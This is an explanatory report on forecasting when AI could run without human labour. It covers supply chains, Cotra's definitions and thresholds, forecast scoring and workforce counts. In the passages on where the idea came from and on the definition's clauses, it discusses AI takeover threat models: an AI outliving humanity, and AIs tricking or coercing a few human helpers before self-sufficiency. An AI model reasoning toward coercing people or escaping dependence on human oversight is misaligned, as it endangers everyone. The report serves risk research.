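# Forecasting AI self-sufficiency and AI's dependence on human labour for policy use

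## What AI would need in order to run without people

Self-sufficient AI is a hypothetical stage of AI development at which AI systems, together with the machines that power, house and build them, could keep running and copying themselves indefinitely even if every human died. No AI system can do this today. AI models run on specialised chips in data centres, and people build, supply and repair all of it. Ajeya Cotra of METR, an organisation that tests AI models, proposed this stage as a forecasting target in *Self-sufficient AI* (2026).

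In work on AI self-sufficiency, the "AI population" means all the copies of AI systems running at a given time. The "AI production stack" means everything needed to make and run them: research, chips, chip factories and their equipment, data centres, power, mining and transport.

### From one model down to a quartz mine

OpenAI trained GPT-5.5, one of its earlier language models, at a data centre in Abilene, Texas, according to OpenAI's *Building the compute infrastructure for the intelligence age*. Researchers and engineers had to develop the model before the hardware could run it. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, defines this workforce as the people who design, train, fine-tune, scale and deploy AI systems. AI agents already do part of their work, and Cotra, in her newsletter Planned Obsolescence, expects AI to manage without people in research sooner than in the physical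 work that supports it.

Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene*, last updated in November 2026, estimates that the computers at the Abilene data centre draw 824 megawatts and match the output of about a million H100s, an older Nvidia chip that analysts use as a unit. Oracle owns the chips, and the site cost about $31 billion. People in data centres like this do fairly ordinary skilled work. Rumage (2026), in *How to Land a Six-Figure Data Center Job*, describes technicians who install servers and trace faults in shifts around the clock, and facilities engineers who maintain the chillers, switchgear, generators and backup batteries. Fluidstack, a data-centre operator, wants its technicians to swap failed components and close the repair ticket within the same shift. OpenAI's job advertisement for Abilene, *Datacenter Networking Technician, AI Compute Deployment*, asks for at least seven years'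 experience and five days a week on site, with much of that time spent inspecting cable and testing optical fibre.

All of this requires electricity. Cleanview's *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More* reports that Crusoe, the company developing the site, obtained a permit for a 360-megawatt gas plant next to the data centre. Crusoe ordered ten turbines in December 2024 and 19 more the following June, with a combined capacity of over a gigawatt. The turbines are adapted jet engines, which Crusoe chose because the larger type that utilities prefer had waiting times of up to seven years. People operate power plants and make replacements for the many parts that can break in a grid. AI Impacts, a research group, puts this dependence first in its list of reasons why current AI could not survive alone.

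AI chips are made in factories called fabs, and the leading one belongs to the Taiwanese company TSMC. Machines already do most of the routine work in a fab, and the work left to people is harder to write down. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a debate published in June 2026, Cotra and Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who covers AI and robotics, disagreed about how much this matters. Lee thought that if everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished and left the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart production. Thousands of workers each know something specific, he argued, such as the settings that stop one particular machine from malfunctioning. This unwritten know-how of skilled workers is called tacit knowledge. Cotra replied that companies will train AI on these tasks because doing so is profitable, and that a sufficiently capable AI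 could also read the textbooks, do the job badly and improve by trial and error. Neither offered a measurement, and Lee said he did not know the industry well enough to hold a strong view.

The evidence is better for one machine on the factory floor, the lithography machine, which prints circuit patterns onto silicon with light. Only the Dutch company ASML supplies the most advanced kind, which makes extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light by hitting droplets of tin with laser pulses 60,000 times a second. ASML's *Our business strategy* describes the work of Edison Alameda, an engineer who supports these machines for customers in Chandler, Arizona. Another team works through the night, so his day starts at seven with a report on the faults of the past 12 hours. When a machine goes down, first-line engineers work on it in person while he reads its data remotely and coordinates them. If they cannot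 fix it, specialists in single modules step in. Alameda specialises in positioning, which includes the stage that carries the silicon wafer. Local staff resolve about 95% of problems, and a regional network takes the rest.

ASML already uses AI to predict and help diagnose failures, but it reports that EUV machines still rely heavily on human expertise. Because ASML sells support, it has some interest in praising its engineers, though it is at least as keen to advertise its AI. The machines also depend on workers outside ASML. ASML's *2025 Annual Report* lists more than 44,000 employees and 5,100 suppliers, and those suppliers provide roughly 80% of what goes into the machines.

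Chipmaking also depends on mined quartz. To make wafers, manufacturers melt refined silicon at more than 1,400°C, dip in a seed crystal and slowly draw out an ingot, which they then slice. The crucible that holds the melt is made of very pure quartz, because impurities would contaminate the silicon, and each crucible is used only once. According to the American Ceramic Society's *Strategic silica sourcing*, Spruce Pine, a small town in North Carolina, supplies roughly 70–90% of the world's quartz for these crucibles. (Cotra describes the wafers themselves as made from this quartz, a common mistake.) Sibelco, the larger of the town's two producers, digs the quartz from two orebodies and purifies it in four processing plants.

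In September 2024 Hurricane Helene shut both producers down. Sibelco's site had only minor damage, but Mining Weekly's *North Carolina quartz mine owner says Helene damage was minimal* reported that the company needed power restored, so the restart depended on line crews. Reporters for Hunterbrook's *WE’VE GOT A LOT OF PEOPLE KILLED HERE* met some of them on the road. Trees lay across every line, the substation was still out, and one lineman had no idea when it would be restored. Sibelco resumed production a little over ten days after the storm, according to Tom's Hardware's *Quartz mine crucial for making chips reopens*. TSMC and other chipmakers expected no serious disruption, and Project Blue's *Sibelco rushes to re-establish HPQ production* explains that they had enough material in stock.

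This route passes through only a few stages of AI's physical supply chain. Globaia's *Machine Intelligence Infrastructure*, an interactive map from 2026, divides that chain into ten layers and 109 stages across 15 countries. At 32 of those stages, a single company, country or site controls most of the world's supply. The map tracks materials, equipment and firms, but has no figures for workers. It is also unclear where such a map should end. Clara Collier, who moderated the debate between Cotra and Lee, pointed out that the chips and energy behind AI are hard to separate from the rest of the economy. The line crews at Spruce Pine, for example, need trucks, fuel and food, and most of the firms that supply those have nothing to do with AI.

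### Keeping, replacing and adding

People keep this stack's existing equipment running, replace what wears out, and add more equipment. A machine that could take over one of these jobs might be useless at another.

Building a data centre takes far more on-site workers than running it. Texas Public Radio's *Officials say data centers can boost local economies* (2026) gives Oracle's figures for Abilene as 9,000 construction jobs and an expected 1,000 long-term ones. Rumage reports 6,400 construction workers and estimates of 100 to 1,000 permanent jobs, which puts Oracle's long-term figure at the top of the range. Even the lowest construction figure is about six times the highest permanent one. However, the construction jobs are temporary, and none of these figures include the people elsewhere who make the turbines, cables and chips.

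The balance looks different for lithography, where keeping old machines productive is clearly a large business. ASML had sales of €32.7 billion in 2025, and a quarter of that, €8.2 billion, came from servicing and upgrading machines that customers already had. It sold 300 new lithography systems in the same year. Sales are a loose guide to labour, though, and an upgrade can raise a machine's output as well as preserve it.

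The need to replace worn-out chips is easy to overlook because it isn't immediate. AI Impacts puts the working life of a graphics processing unit (GPU), the type of chip that runs most AI, at about five to seven years. If that figure holds at Abilene, the site would need new chips equivalent to between 145,000 and 205,000 H100s in an average year to stay the same size. This calculation is illustrative, not a forecast, but it shows why an AI that could run a data centre perfectly would still lose computing capacity over time if it could not make chips. Its existing chips would keep it running for a while, as stocks kept chipmakers going through the hurricane, but those stocks had to be refilled by someone.

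An AI population could grow for a while without any new hardware. Cotra suggests that AI systems might distil themselves, which means training smaller models to imitate larger ones, so that more copies fit on the same chips. She expects such savings to run out eventually. Further growth would then require more mines, fabs, buildings and power stations and, in the long run, new sources of energy and raw materials as the old ones fail. All of these are slow to develop compared with software. For example, chips from a new production line reach shops more than a year after the lithography machine is delivered, according to heise online's *Lithography systems*.

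Human labour has always limited industrial expansion, because machines made workers more productive but still needed people to run them. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that this limit would disappear if AI and dexterous robots could replace almost all skilled human labour, allowing industry to double in size many times over. Its scenario includes an intermediate period in which AI systems produce designs and manage the people who carry them out. *Reframing AGI Confrontation with Off Earth Autonomy* (2026) describes a similarly gradual course for machines in space, which would at first import precision components, specialised tools and spare parts from Earth, then make more of them locally over time. Both papers treat dependence on people as something that shrinks gradually, but they reason about what could happen and do not measure how far the process has progressed.

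### Where the idea came from

In December 2024 Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the Ethereum blockchain, posted a definition of artificial general intelligence (AGI) on the social network X. The term usually means AI that matches or exceeds people at nearly all intellectual work. Buterin instead defined it as AI powerful enough that, if all humans suddenly vanished and it had robot bodies to act through, it could carry on civilisation independently. Coinlive and ChainCatcher's *Vitalik* republished the post in slightly different versions. Buterin conceded that his definition would be very hard to measure, but he valued it because it marked the point at which AI stops being a tool that constantly needs human input.

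Cotra took up the idea in January 2026, during another argument about whether AGI had already arrived. The policy writer Dean Ball had said that Claude Opus 4.5, then a recent Anthropic model, basically qualified. Cotra disagreed, noting that the model could not yet run a vending machine at a profit, but she thought the term "AGI" had become too vague to be worth arguing over and proposed "self-sufficient AI" instead. Buterin assumes the robot bodies, whereas Cotra requires that the robots, factories and power plants already exist and that AI can operate them. Even a brilliant AI would not meet her milestone if people still did all the maintenance.

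Cotra is interested in the question because she studies whether AI systems could take over the world. If an AI killed everyone before it could sustain itself, it would soon lose its power supply and stop running. AI Impacts makes the same argument at greater length, in response to a 2022 text by the AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky that compares losing to a powerful AI with everyone on Earth dropping dead in the same second. The argument assumes that the AI has long-term goals and needs to survive to pursue them. It does not rule out an AI seizing control while people still do the physical work, a possibility Cotra accepts. The date of self-sufficiency is therefore a rough earliest date only for deliberate extinction by an AI that intends to outlive humanity.

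By the June debate, Cotra was calling self-sufficiency a late milestone and saying that one or more weaker ones would probably matter more to policymakers. She and Lee discussed two: how many people a given AI population needs, and whether those people must be experts or could just follow an AI's instructions. Cotra cared about the number because once it falls to thousands or hundreds, a small group of coerced or willing helpers might be enough. Lee, who expects full self-sufficiency decades later than Cotra does, agreed that AI could direct willing people through cameras and earpieces a decade or more before robots could replace them.

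### How a forecast works

A probability forecast states how likely an event is by a given date. In the debate, Lee put the chance of self-sufficient AI within 20 years at less than 10%. If it arrived in 2040, he would not strictly have been wrong, since events with a 10% chance do sometimes happen. Judging a forecaster requires a record of many forecasts, in which about one in ten of the events given a 10% chance should occur. A common scoring method, the Brier score, squares the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A 10% forecast scores 0.01 if the event does not happen and 0.81 if it does. Lower scores are better, so the method penalises confident mistakes heavily.

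A median date is the date by which the forecaster thinks the event is as likely as not to have happened. Lee's was 50 years away, and he gave a 10 or 20% chance that it would never happen. Counting from 2026, his answers imply a less than 10% chance by 2046 and a 50% chance by 2076, with another 30 to 40% spread over the years after that. Forecasters prefer medians partly because an average cannot include "never". But a median doesn't show how likely the forecaster considers other dates, so two people could both answer 2076 even if one thought 2035 quite possible and the other thought it absurd.

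The resolution criterion is the rule that settles whether the event has happened. For example, a question about whether AI will run a data centre without people by 2030 has to specify for how long, whether a human may deliver spare parts, and who checks. Such choices can change the answer a great deal. Cotra estimates in Planned Obsolescence that, for forecasters who expect powerful AI within a few years, changing the definition can easily double or triple the median forecast. Self-sufficient AI is also hard to test for because its definition depends on what would happen if everyone died. Nobody can run that test, so a usable criterion has to rest on evidence that people can gather while they are still alive and working.

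## Defining the threshold so that a forecast can be scored

Cotra defines self-sufficient AI as AI systems and infrastructure that would keep copying themselves indefinitely if every human suddenly died. Two people can accept this definition and still forecast different events, because it leaves several choices open, some of which could move the date by years.

### The clauses of the definition

In the thought experiment, everyone dies, including people who have nothing to do with AI, so nobody has to decide where the AI production stack ends or whether it includes the farmers who feed the line crews. Because the deaths are sudden, the AIs get no final year of human labour in which to build what they lack. Cotra accepts that AIs might trick or coerce people into building it, but that work would have to be finished before the deaths. The scenario is mild in other ways. AIs that could pass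 this test might still lose a war, because in the scenario every machine and warehouse survives intact and no one is left to cut the power or compete for it.

Unlike Buterin, Cotra counts only machines that already exist, though she allows that capable AIs might find a way to make up for missing robots in time. She prefers this stricter condition because she expects AI companies, chip factories and their suppliers to automate as fast as they can, so that deployment trails capability by a couple of years at most. She wants the forecast to show the important disagreement between her and anyone who expects a much longer delay.

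The drawback is that one date then combines two predictions. Suppose two forecasters both expect capable AI in 2035, but one allows two years for installing it and the other allows twenty. Their dates for self-sufficiency will be 2037 and 2055, and a reader can't tell from those whether they disagree about when AI will be capable or how long it will take to install. A gap between what AI can do and what it is used for could also persist for reasons other than slow adoption. *We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) models an economy with AGI and separates the work computers could do from the work it makes sense to give them. Computing capacity is limited, so some jobs may stay with people because people are cheaper. Such an economy might employ humans for decades in jobs machines could take over in an emergency. It is therefore worth asking forecasters for both the date of capable AI and the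 date of self-sufficiency.

AIs could meet the threshold using any kind of hardware. Cotra starts from chips and robots like today's but expects an AI civilisation to end up on something unrecognisable, perhaps microscopic machines that replicate within hours. In a debate with Lee, she added that some partly biological technology might arrive before large numbers of robots do, while Lee thought it plausible that such technology would take decades to develop. A question restricted to humanoid robots and chip factories would be much easier to check, but it would resolve as "no" if AIs became independent by another route, which is a serious flaw in a question about extinction risk. The unrestricted question is therefore better for the headline forecast, though the restricted one suits indicators of progress towards the threshold.

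Cotra does not list the spare parts that the AIs start with, but she evidently includes existing inventory. In a forecast for the end of 2026, in Planned Obsolescence, she lets them use the roughly 10,000 humanoid robots then in yearly production and any other machines lying around. Stocks only delay the need to make new parts, but their size matters because AIs with three years of spare chips have much longer to learn to make chips than AIs with three weeks' worth. A question can deal with this by counting only the stocks that exist on the day of the imagined deaths.

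The remaining choice is whether the threshold should require growth or only survival. Cotra's forecast for 2026 required both. She gave a 2.5% chance to AIs that could survive without humans, repair their own hardware and keep increasing in number until they reached hard physical limits, such as the number of AIs that the Earth can support. Survival alone is a lower threshold, and it would be enough for an AI that intended to outlive humanity.

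The gap between survival and growth may be small in a productive automated economy. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, uses US government tables of what 402 industries buy from one another to estimate that a fully automated economy with 2017 production methods could double its output about every year. An economy with that much to spare after replacing its worn-out equipment would easily pass both tests. The choice of test matters more if machines can only just sustain the economy without people. Under either test, an assessor can't observe whether the economy would last "indefinitely" and needs a finite period instead, such as the time it takes to replace every chip, machine and robot once.

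### The removal test

Later in 2026, in Planned Obsolescence, Cotra proposed a way to grade dependence on people. Take a sector of the economy, suppose that nobody can do any of the work that people now do there, and ask how far output falls:

loss = 1 − (output without humans ÷ output with humans)

A sector that makes 200 units a day with people and 20 without them has a loss of 90%. According to Cotra, the loss in every major sector has always been 100%. Tractors and combine harvesters do not till and harvest on their own, so if all human farm work stopped, people would starve as surely as their medieval ancestors would have.

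A sector reaches adequacy when its loss first drops below 100%, even if the machines work slowly and wastefully. It reaches parity when removing the AIs would slow it more than removing the humans would. It reaches supremacy when removing the humans would raise output, which makes the loss negative. Chess has already reached supremacy. A human partner does best by deferring to the computer on every move, so the way to win the most games per dollar is to let the computer play by itself. Buterin, in the post that Coinlive republished, defines superintelligence in nearly the same way, as the point where humans no longer add anything to productivity, and he also uses chess as an example.

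If removing the humans would cut output by 60%, removing the machines would usually cut it by more than 40%, because people and machines need each other. Cotra guesses that farm yields would fall by well over 90% without machinery. They would fall by 100% without people, so the two losses add up to more than 190%. The simplest model of such a sector multiplies the input from people by the input from machines. Removing either leaves no output, so the losses total 200%. If people and machines instead work separately, total output is the sum of what each produces. Where people make 30 units and machines make 70, the losses are 30% and 70%, which total 100%. The total can also be lower than 100%. If a factory has a human repair crew and a robotic one, and either could do all the repairs, losing just one of them would not reduce output.

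In Restrepo's model, as computing capacity grows, computers eventually do some of every kind of work that growth depends on, such as producing energy and maintaining infrastructure, although people may do some of it too. From then on, in the simplest version, output depends on the sum of computing capacity and human labour, with each worker counted as the computing needed to replace them. Removing people would reduce output by their share of that sum, which shrinks towards zero as computing expands. Removing them would never increase output, because every worker saves some computing and the model doesn't count any resources used in working with them. Cotra's threshold of supremacy depends on counting those resources, which she describes as the overhead of dealing with humans and the food they need. To score a forecast of it, an assessor would have to subtract them from output.

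The definition of output also affects whether people would still be needed to produce it. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) disputes Restrepo's claim that humans would not be missed, because people would still need to set goals, verify what AI produces and accept liability for it. This objection is reasonable if output means goods and services that people value, but it is much weaker for self-sufficiency. AIs on their own would have nobody to be liable to, although something would still have to check that the chips work. The natural unit of output for AI production is therefore working chips and the power to run them, rather than dollars.

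The test also needs a time limit. IMD's *Beyond chatbots* (2025) describes a FANUC plant near Mount Fuji where robots have assembled other robots since 2001, with no lights, heating or human supervision. If all human work stopped tonight, that plant might well still be running tomorrow morning, and a one-day test would show hardly any loss of output. But the plant needs electricity and materials from outside and, eventually, repairs, so a short test would make it look more independent than it is. A long test gives AI time to learn jobs it could not do on the first day, so output might fall to nothing and then recover.

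### Six milestones for research and production

Cotra applies the three levels to two domains, AI research and AI production (the rest of the AI production stack), which gives six milestones. She chose these domains because she expects them to set the pace for the rest of the economy.

Research adequacy means that AI could advance the field at all without people. When Planned Obsolescence published the scheme, Cotra thought that AI had probably not reached this threshold, and that even giant teams of agents would get stuck within weeks. She was not certain, because tens of thousands of agents writing large amounts of terrible code might move research forward a bit over several years. Research parity would in effect increase the number of researchers from today's thousands to millions. Cotra expects research supremacy soon afterwards, since the AI researchers would be improving themselves.

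For AI production, adequacy means that machines could make at least some working chips, and the power to run them, with no human work at any stage. Cotra argues that AIs produced by automated research would learn physical skills from far less data than current systems need. Reaching adequacy, parity and supremacy in production would then mostly require installing AI in enough places and building enough machines for it to operate. Production supremacy is well beyond self-sufficiency. She thinks it would take such a wide range of skills that humans would hinder any physical project with a clear measure of success, from mining ore to sending something into space.

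Production adequacy is the closest of the six to self-sufficiency, but it is less demanding. A stack that made one chip a month would meet it, even though its existing chips would be wearing out far faster than it replaced them.

For research, Cotra also uses a cut-off between parity and supremacy. In her predictions for 2026, also in Planned Obsolescence, she counts AI research as fully automated if the leading AI company could fire all its technical staff and its progress on relevant benchmarks would slow by less than 25%. At exactly 25%, a year's progress would take 16 months. She calls the number arbitrary and places it somewhat beyond parity. That placement is correct as long as the slowdown from removing the people and the slowdown from removing the AIs add up to at least 100%, because if the first is less than 25%, the second must be more than 75%. It would be wrong in a company where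 either group could do nearly all the work alone.

The wording has two other gaps. Only one company loses its staff, so its AIs could keep using ideas from human researchers at rival firms. And if the company's models already score close to 100% on the benchmarks, their scores can barely improve, with or without the staff. A stricter question would suppose that every leading company loses its technical staff, and would use a measure with no maximum score.

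### Weaker thresholds

Cotra and Lee discussed combining the two weaker thresholds, on the number and the skill of supporting workers, into one where a thousand unskilled people sustain an AI population by following its instructions. Cotra imagined millions of robots doing most of the physical work and people doing the rest, as in almost fully automated factories where someone still picks things up and puts them down. Lee thought it would take far more than thousands of people. He first suggested tens of millions, then said he didn't know whether it would be millions or hundreds of millions. Part of his reason was that the work is spread around the world. If robots do 99% of the work at a mine in Chile, somebody still has to be there for the remaining 1%, and that person can't also be repairing fibre-optic cables on another continent.

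A threshold based on the number of human workers has to state the size of the AI population, since a smaller population needs fewer mines and factories. It also has to state how long the workers must keep the AIs running and whether the count includes the people who support them. If a thousand technicians depend on a hundred thousand farmers and drivers, counting only the technicians understates how much human labour the AIs need.

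A workable criterion for skill is whether people with no experience could take over the jobs within, say, a month, guided only by an AI. The essay *The industrial explosion* predicts that AI-directed human labour will come before fully autonomous robot factories, because it requires progress only in AI's cognitive abilities.

The number of workers an AI population needs and the skill they must have can lead to opposite conclusions about how dependent it is on human labour. An AI population that needs 500 particular lithography engineers has a small workforce but could lose all of them in a strike or an epidemic, while one that needs 50,000 people who can follow instructions could recruit almost anyone.

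### A chip industry with 3,000 people left

In a hypothetical scenario, AI and robots run the world's chip industry with help from only 3,000 people, who replace failed modules in lithography machines and handle whatever the robots can't reach. Which thresholds this industry has passed depends on what would happen to that work if the people stopped doing it.

If no machine can replace the modules, production ends once enough of them fail. The loss is then 100%, so the industry has not reached adequacy, even though people do only a tiny share of the work. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) states this formally: if even one essential physical task is impossible to automate, unlimited computing capacity does not free the economy from human labour. Rapid growth is poor evidence of independence, because such an industry could still expand very quickly. Binder points out that if humans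 still had to handle one task in 20, production could grow 20-fold before it needed more workers, because people could move from the other 19 tasks.

Now suppose that robots can replace the modules, but so badly that output falls to 5% of normal. The industry has reached adequacy. It has probably also reached parity, because 3,000 people could not run the world's chip factories by hand, so removing the AIs would eliminate nearly all the output.

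Whether the AI population survives depends on how fast its chips wear out. If chips last six years, about 17% of them fail each year. If the industry normally makes enough chips each year to equal half the installed stock, then at 5% of normal output it makes only 2.5% of the original stock. The stock shrinks until yearly failures match yearly production, which happens at about 15% of its original size. If robots could also keep the factories and one another in repair, the AIs would have survived without growing. To replace every chip that failed, the industry would have to retain at least a third of its normal output, a loss of no more than 67%.

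If everything else in the economy ran without people, the results would be as follows.

| Threshold | Machines can't do one essential job | Machines do every job, at 5% of normal output |
|---|---|---|
| Adequacy | Not met | Met |
| Parity | Not met, since both losses are 100% | Probably met |
| Supremacy | Not met | Not met |
| Survival without people | Not met | Met, at about 15% of the original size |
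| Growth without people, as Cotra requires | Not met | Not met |
| Fewer than 10,000 supporting workers | Met | Met |
| Only unskilled workers under AI direction | Met if newcomers could do the 3,000 jobs | Met if newcomers could do the 3,000 jobs |

### Scoring a test that nobody can run

An assessor might not know which column applied. Robots would rarely replace modules while 3,000 better engineers were available, so there would be little evidence of how well they could do it. Cotra expects a period in which AIs do most of the research, robots are common and people still perform some tasks, but nobody is sure how replaceable those people are. AIs could also reach research adequacy without anyone noticing, because no company would hand its research over to them as soon as they could barely manage it.

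Nobody can test AI self-sufficiency by removing every human, but smaller trials are possible. For example, a plant's owner could keep people out for three months, or an AI company could run one project without its technical staff. Each trial would still depend on supplies from places where people worked, and even many successes would be weaker evidence of full self-sufficiency than they seem. If assessors were 99% sure that each of the 109 stages on Globaia's map could run without people, and their errors were independent, the chance that all the stages could do so would be only about 33%. The true chance would probably be higher, because the same general-purpose robots might work at many stages, so the errors would not be fully independent.

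The remaining option is to rely on judgement. Cotra writes in Planned Obsolescence that she will go by the opinion of friends who understand current AI well for predictions that are hard to test directly. This is fine for a personal list, but a public forecast needs named judges and a rule that everyone knows in advance. For example, a panel could estimate every year how likely it is that AIs would outlast humanity. Forecasters would then predict when the panel's median estimate will first exceed 10% and when it will first exceed 90%. The years between those two crossings are the ambiguous period. Each crossing either happens by a given date or does not, so the Brier score works normally. However, it would reward skill at predicting the panel, which might share the forecasters' mistakes.

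### Formal thresholds

A measured quantity would be better than a panel's opinion. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, proposes one for AI research:

R = χa ÷ σ

Here a is the amount by which an improvement in AI's research ability raises the productivity of later research, χ is the fraction of that gain, between 0 and 1, that survives testing, integration and training to reach the next system, and σ is the rate at which further progress becomes harder. When R is above 1, small improvements grow from one generation of AI to the next, and when it is below 1, they fade. In one of Burtsev's scenarios, a stays at 3, while χ starts at 0.5 and σ at 2, so R is 0.75. As AI improves, χ rises to about 0.88 and σ to 2.5, which raises R to about 1.06. Later, the increasing difficulty of research pushes R back below 1.

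R is not a usable threshold for self-sufficient AI. Burtsev allows human researchers to remain part of the system, and χ can be high with many people involved as long as they evaluate and integrate AI's work efficiently. In a laboratory where people approved every experiment within an hour, R could be well above 1, yet progress would stop without them. The model also treats hardware and power as a separate constraint. R is not ready to be used as a threshold for self-accelerating research either, because existing evidence does not determine a, χ or σ, and Burtsev's scenario values are only illustrative.

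*Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026) defines a financial threshold. Automation reaches "breakaway" when income from capital and AI labour can pay for further automation without any savings from human wages. People could still be doing essential work at that point, so the threshold does not measure independence from human labour either.

A closer match comes from Zaccone, Tunstall and Ausubel (2026), in *When will androids outnumber humans?*, who treat humanoid robots as a population with births and deaths. Their production–feedback number is

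P = (r ÷ δ) × e^(Ka)

where r is the basic rate at which each working robot contributes to making new ones, δ is the rate at which robots retire, and a is the number of robots in billions. K describes how a larger population changes each robot's productivity. When P is 1, robots make just enough new robots to replace those that retire, and above 1 their number grows. This is the distinction between survival and growth in a single figure. If K is positive, the outcome can also depend on the size of the starting population. With illustrative values of 0.8 for r ÷ δ and 0.5 for K, fewer than about 446 million robots would dwindle, while a larger number would multiply.

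Zaccone and colleagues have no production data from which to estimate r or K, because robots do not yet make robots on the scale that the model describes. They count only humanoids, which excludes factory arms and self-driving vehicles, and a robot's contribution to production can be large without people's contribution being zero. (They also use "parity" for the date when robots equal humans in number, which has nothing to do with Cotra's parity.)

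Binder's approach covers all kinds of machines and builds on the mathematician John von Neumann's method for calculating the fastest possible growth of an economy that produces all its own inputs. Binder assumes that machines have replaced human labour and calculates how fast such an economy would grow. An assessor could test that assumption with the same mathematics by deleting every process that still needs a person and calculating whether the remaining processes could reproduce themselves. A maximum growth rate of zero would mean that the economy could only just sustain itself, and a positive rate would meet Cotra's definition for as long as resources lasted. The calculation would require a list of the processes in the AI production stack that still need people, which Cotra was still asking for someone to make in June 2026.

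## Counting the people AI systems need today

In her debate with Lee, Cotra guessed that it takes tens of millions of people to sustain the current AI population. She gave no calculation and said she didn't know the real number. She wanted someone to map the AI production stack in detail, so that researchers could count the people, machines and power plants behind a population of millions of AIs and track how the number of people falls.

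As of December 2026, nobody seems to have published such a map, although parts of one exist. Globaia's map traces 213 dependencies between stages and marks 394 mines, factories and offices, but doesn't give their headcounts. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) follows the chain from mined minerals to the finished model, but measures how few companies control each step. *GenAI's Human Infrastructure Challenge*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, models demand only for skilled trades in the American building boom. *The AI Industrial Explosion*, a series of posts, goes furthest in listing the work people do, but for an imagined economy that builds copies of itself.

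Secrecy explains part of the gap. *The politics of artificial intelligence supply chains* (Muldoon, Valdivia and Badger, 2025) reports that many companies in the chain treat their suppliers' identities as a strategic secret, and that some AI vendors obscure how much human labour their products require. Anyone who wants a number therefore has to decide what to count and then estimate it.

### Three numbers that are easy to confuse

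Three ways of counting workers give different results for a hypothetical power station with 100 workers that sells 2% of its electricity to an AI data centre and the rest to a city. The attributed workforce is the workers whose jobs today's AI spending pays for, so it includes two of the station's workers. A count of everyone whose absence would stop the system would include all 100, because the data centre would lose power if the whole staff walked out. The minimum workforce is the smallest number of people who could keep a stated AI population running. Perhaps 40 people could run one turbine, which would more than meet the data centre's needs.

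The attributed workforce isn't always the smallest of these numbers, because it includes people who aren't needed to keep the existing AI population running. Meta's Hyperion data centre in Louisiana will take about 7,500 construction workers to build, according to Information Age, an Australian technology publication. AI spending pays for all those jobs, but every AI now in use would keep running if the builders stopped work tomorrow.

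Counting everyone whose absence would stop the system is hard because people can cover for one another. An assessor who considered removing one worker at a time might conclude that nobody was essential. It makes more sense to consider removing a whole occupation at once, just as Cotra's removal test considers removing a whole sector.

Cotra also asked how many people could drop dead today without affecting the AIs. If someone could choose who survived, the answer would be everyone outside the minimum workforce. If the deaths were random, far fewer people could die without affecting the AIs, because some of the dead would belong to small groups of specialists. Suppose chipmaking depends on 2,000 teams of five, each with knowledge that nobody else has. If half of all people died at random, each team would have a 1 in 32 chance of losing all its members, so about 62 teams would disappear. Cotra's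 guess of tens of millions is about the people AI needs now, so it fits the minimum workforce best. However, the data that companies and governments collect are better suited to estimating the attributed workforce.

### Adding up headcounts

The most direct method is to multiply the number of people in each layer of the stack by the share of their work that serves AI, then add up the results. Headcounts are often public, but these shares rarely are.

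AI laboratories are the easiest layer to count because nearly all of their work serves AI. The Foundation for American Innovation's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* (February 2026) put the workforce of each leading American laboratory in the single-digit thousands. Five laboratories with 5,000 people each would employ 25,000. Laboratories inside larger companies are harder to count separately. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga, 2026) notes that Google and Meta do not disclose the revenues and profits of their AI research units, and that official statistics usually cover a broad technology sector rather than AI alone.

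Laboratory headcounts also miss most of the people who label training data and check what models produce. *The dual footprint of artificial intelligence* (2025) reports that few of these workers have formal employee status. *How AI's Labor Supply Chains Fail Workers* (Arends, 2026) cites a count by the Dutch research group SOMO of almost 500 companies in AI data collection and labelling. After Meta ended a contract with one of them, Sama, the company announced in April that it was laying off more than 1,000 people in Nairobi who would never have been included in Meta's own headcount.

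Market estimates are a poor substitute for a headcount. One firm valued this business at $3.77 billion in 2024 and another at $1.2 billion, probably partly because they defined it differently. At an illustrative cost of $10,000 per worker per year, those figures would correspond to 377,000 and 120,000 full-time workers. Many workers in this business prepare data for future models, so they belong in the attributed workforce even if existing models could run without them.

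Data centres employ few people once they are running. According to a DCGeeks analysis cited by Information Age, AI data centres typically employ between 15 and 300 workers, with one lasting job for every $33 million invested in a large, efficient site. Hyperion, at $50 billion, will have about 1,000 permanent jobs, or one per $50 million. Oracle's figure of 1,000 long-term jobs at Abilene is equivalent to one per $31 million. The developers of a planned site at Western Downs in Queensland expect 1,400 direct operational jobs, twice as many as the DCGeeks ratio implies. Developers have a reason to give high estimates when they seek local support, and the number could also fall if the robots that Meta is testing for routine maintenance work well.

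Construction takes far more people. Dwarkesh Podcast's *Thoughts on the AI buildout* gives a workforce of over 5,000 for the 1.2-gigawatt Abilene site, while other reports give 6,400 and 9,000. At the lowest of these figures, building 100 gigawatts of data centres at once would take more than 400,000 people, though larger projects should need fewer people per gigawatt. According to CSIS, the main American electricians' union wants to bring over 100,000 people into the trade for AI data centres.

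The estimate for a chipmaker depends more on the share of its work attributed to AI than on its headcount. TSMC employed about 84,000 people at the end of 2024 and told investors that AI accelerators, the chips that train and run models, had brought in a mid-teens percentage of its revenue that year. If workers are allocated by revenue, a 15% share means about 12,600 of them serve AI. Allocating them by number of chips gives a much lower figure, because AI chips are few and expensive. Muldoon and colleagues cite an estimate that chips for training AI in data centres make up less than 1% of all high-end chips. If that share held at TSMC, fewer than 840 of its workers would be counted as serving AI.

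A better basis would be the share of factory capacity that AI chips use. Epoch AI estimates the world's quarterly supply of advanced wafers, chip packaging and fast memory, then uses sales figures to work out the share of each that went into AI chips, allowing for manufacturing delays and unsold stock. Multiplying those shares by the workforce at each stage would give a defensible count. The same shares could also be applied to ASML. If 60% of ASML's work served advanced chip factories and a quarter of those factories' capacity went to AI, then 15% of ASML's employees would count towards the attributed workforce. ASML does not publish such a breakdown.

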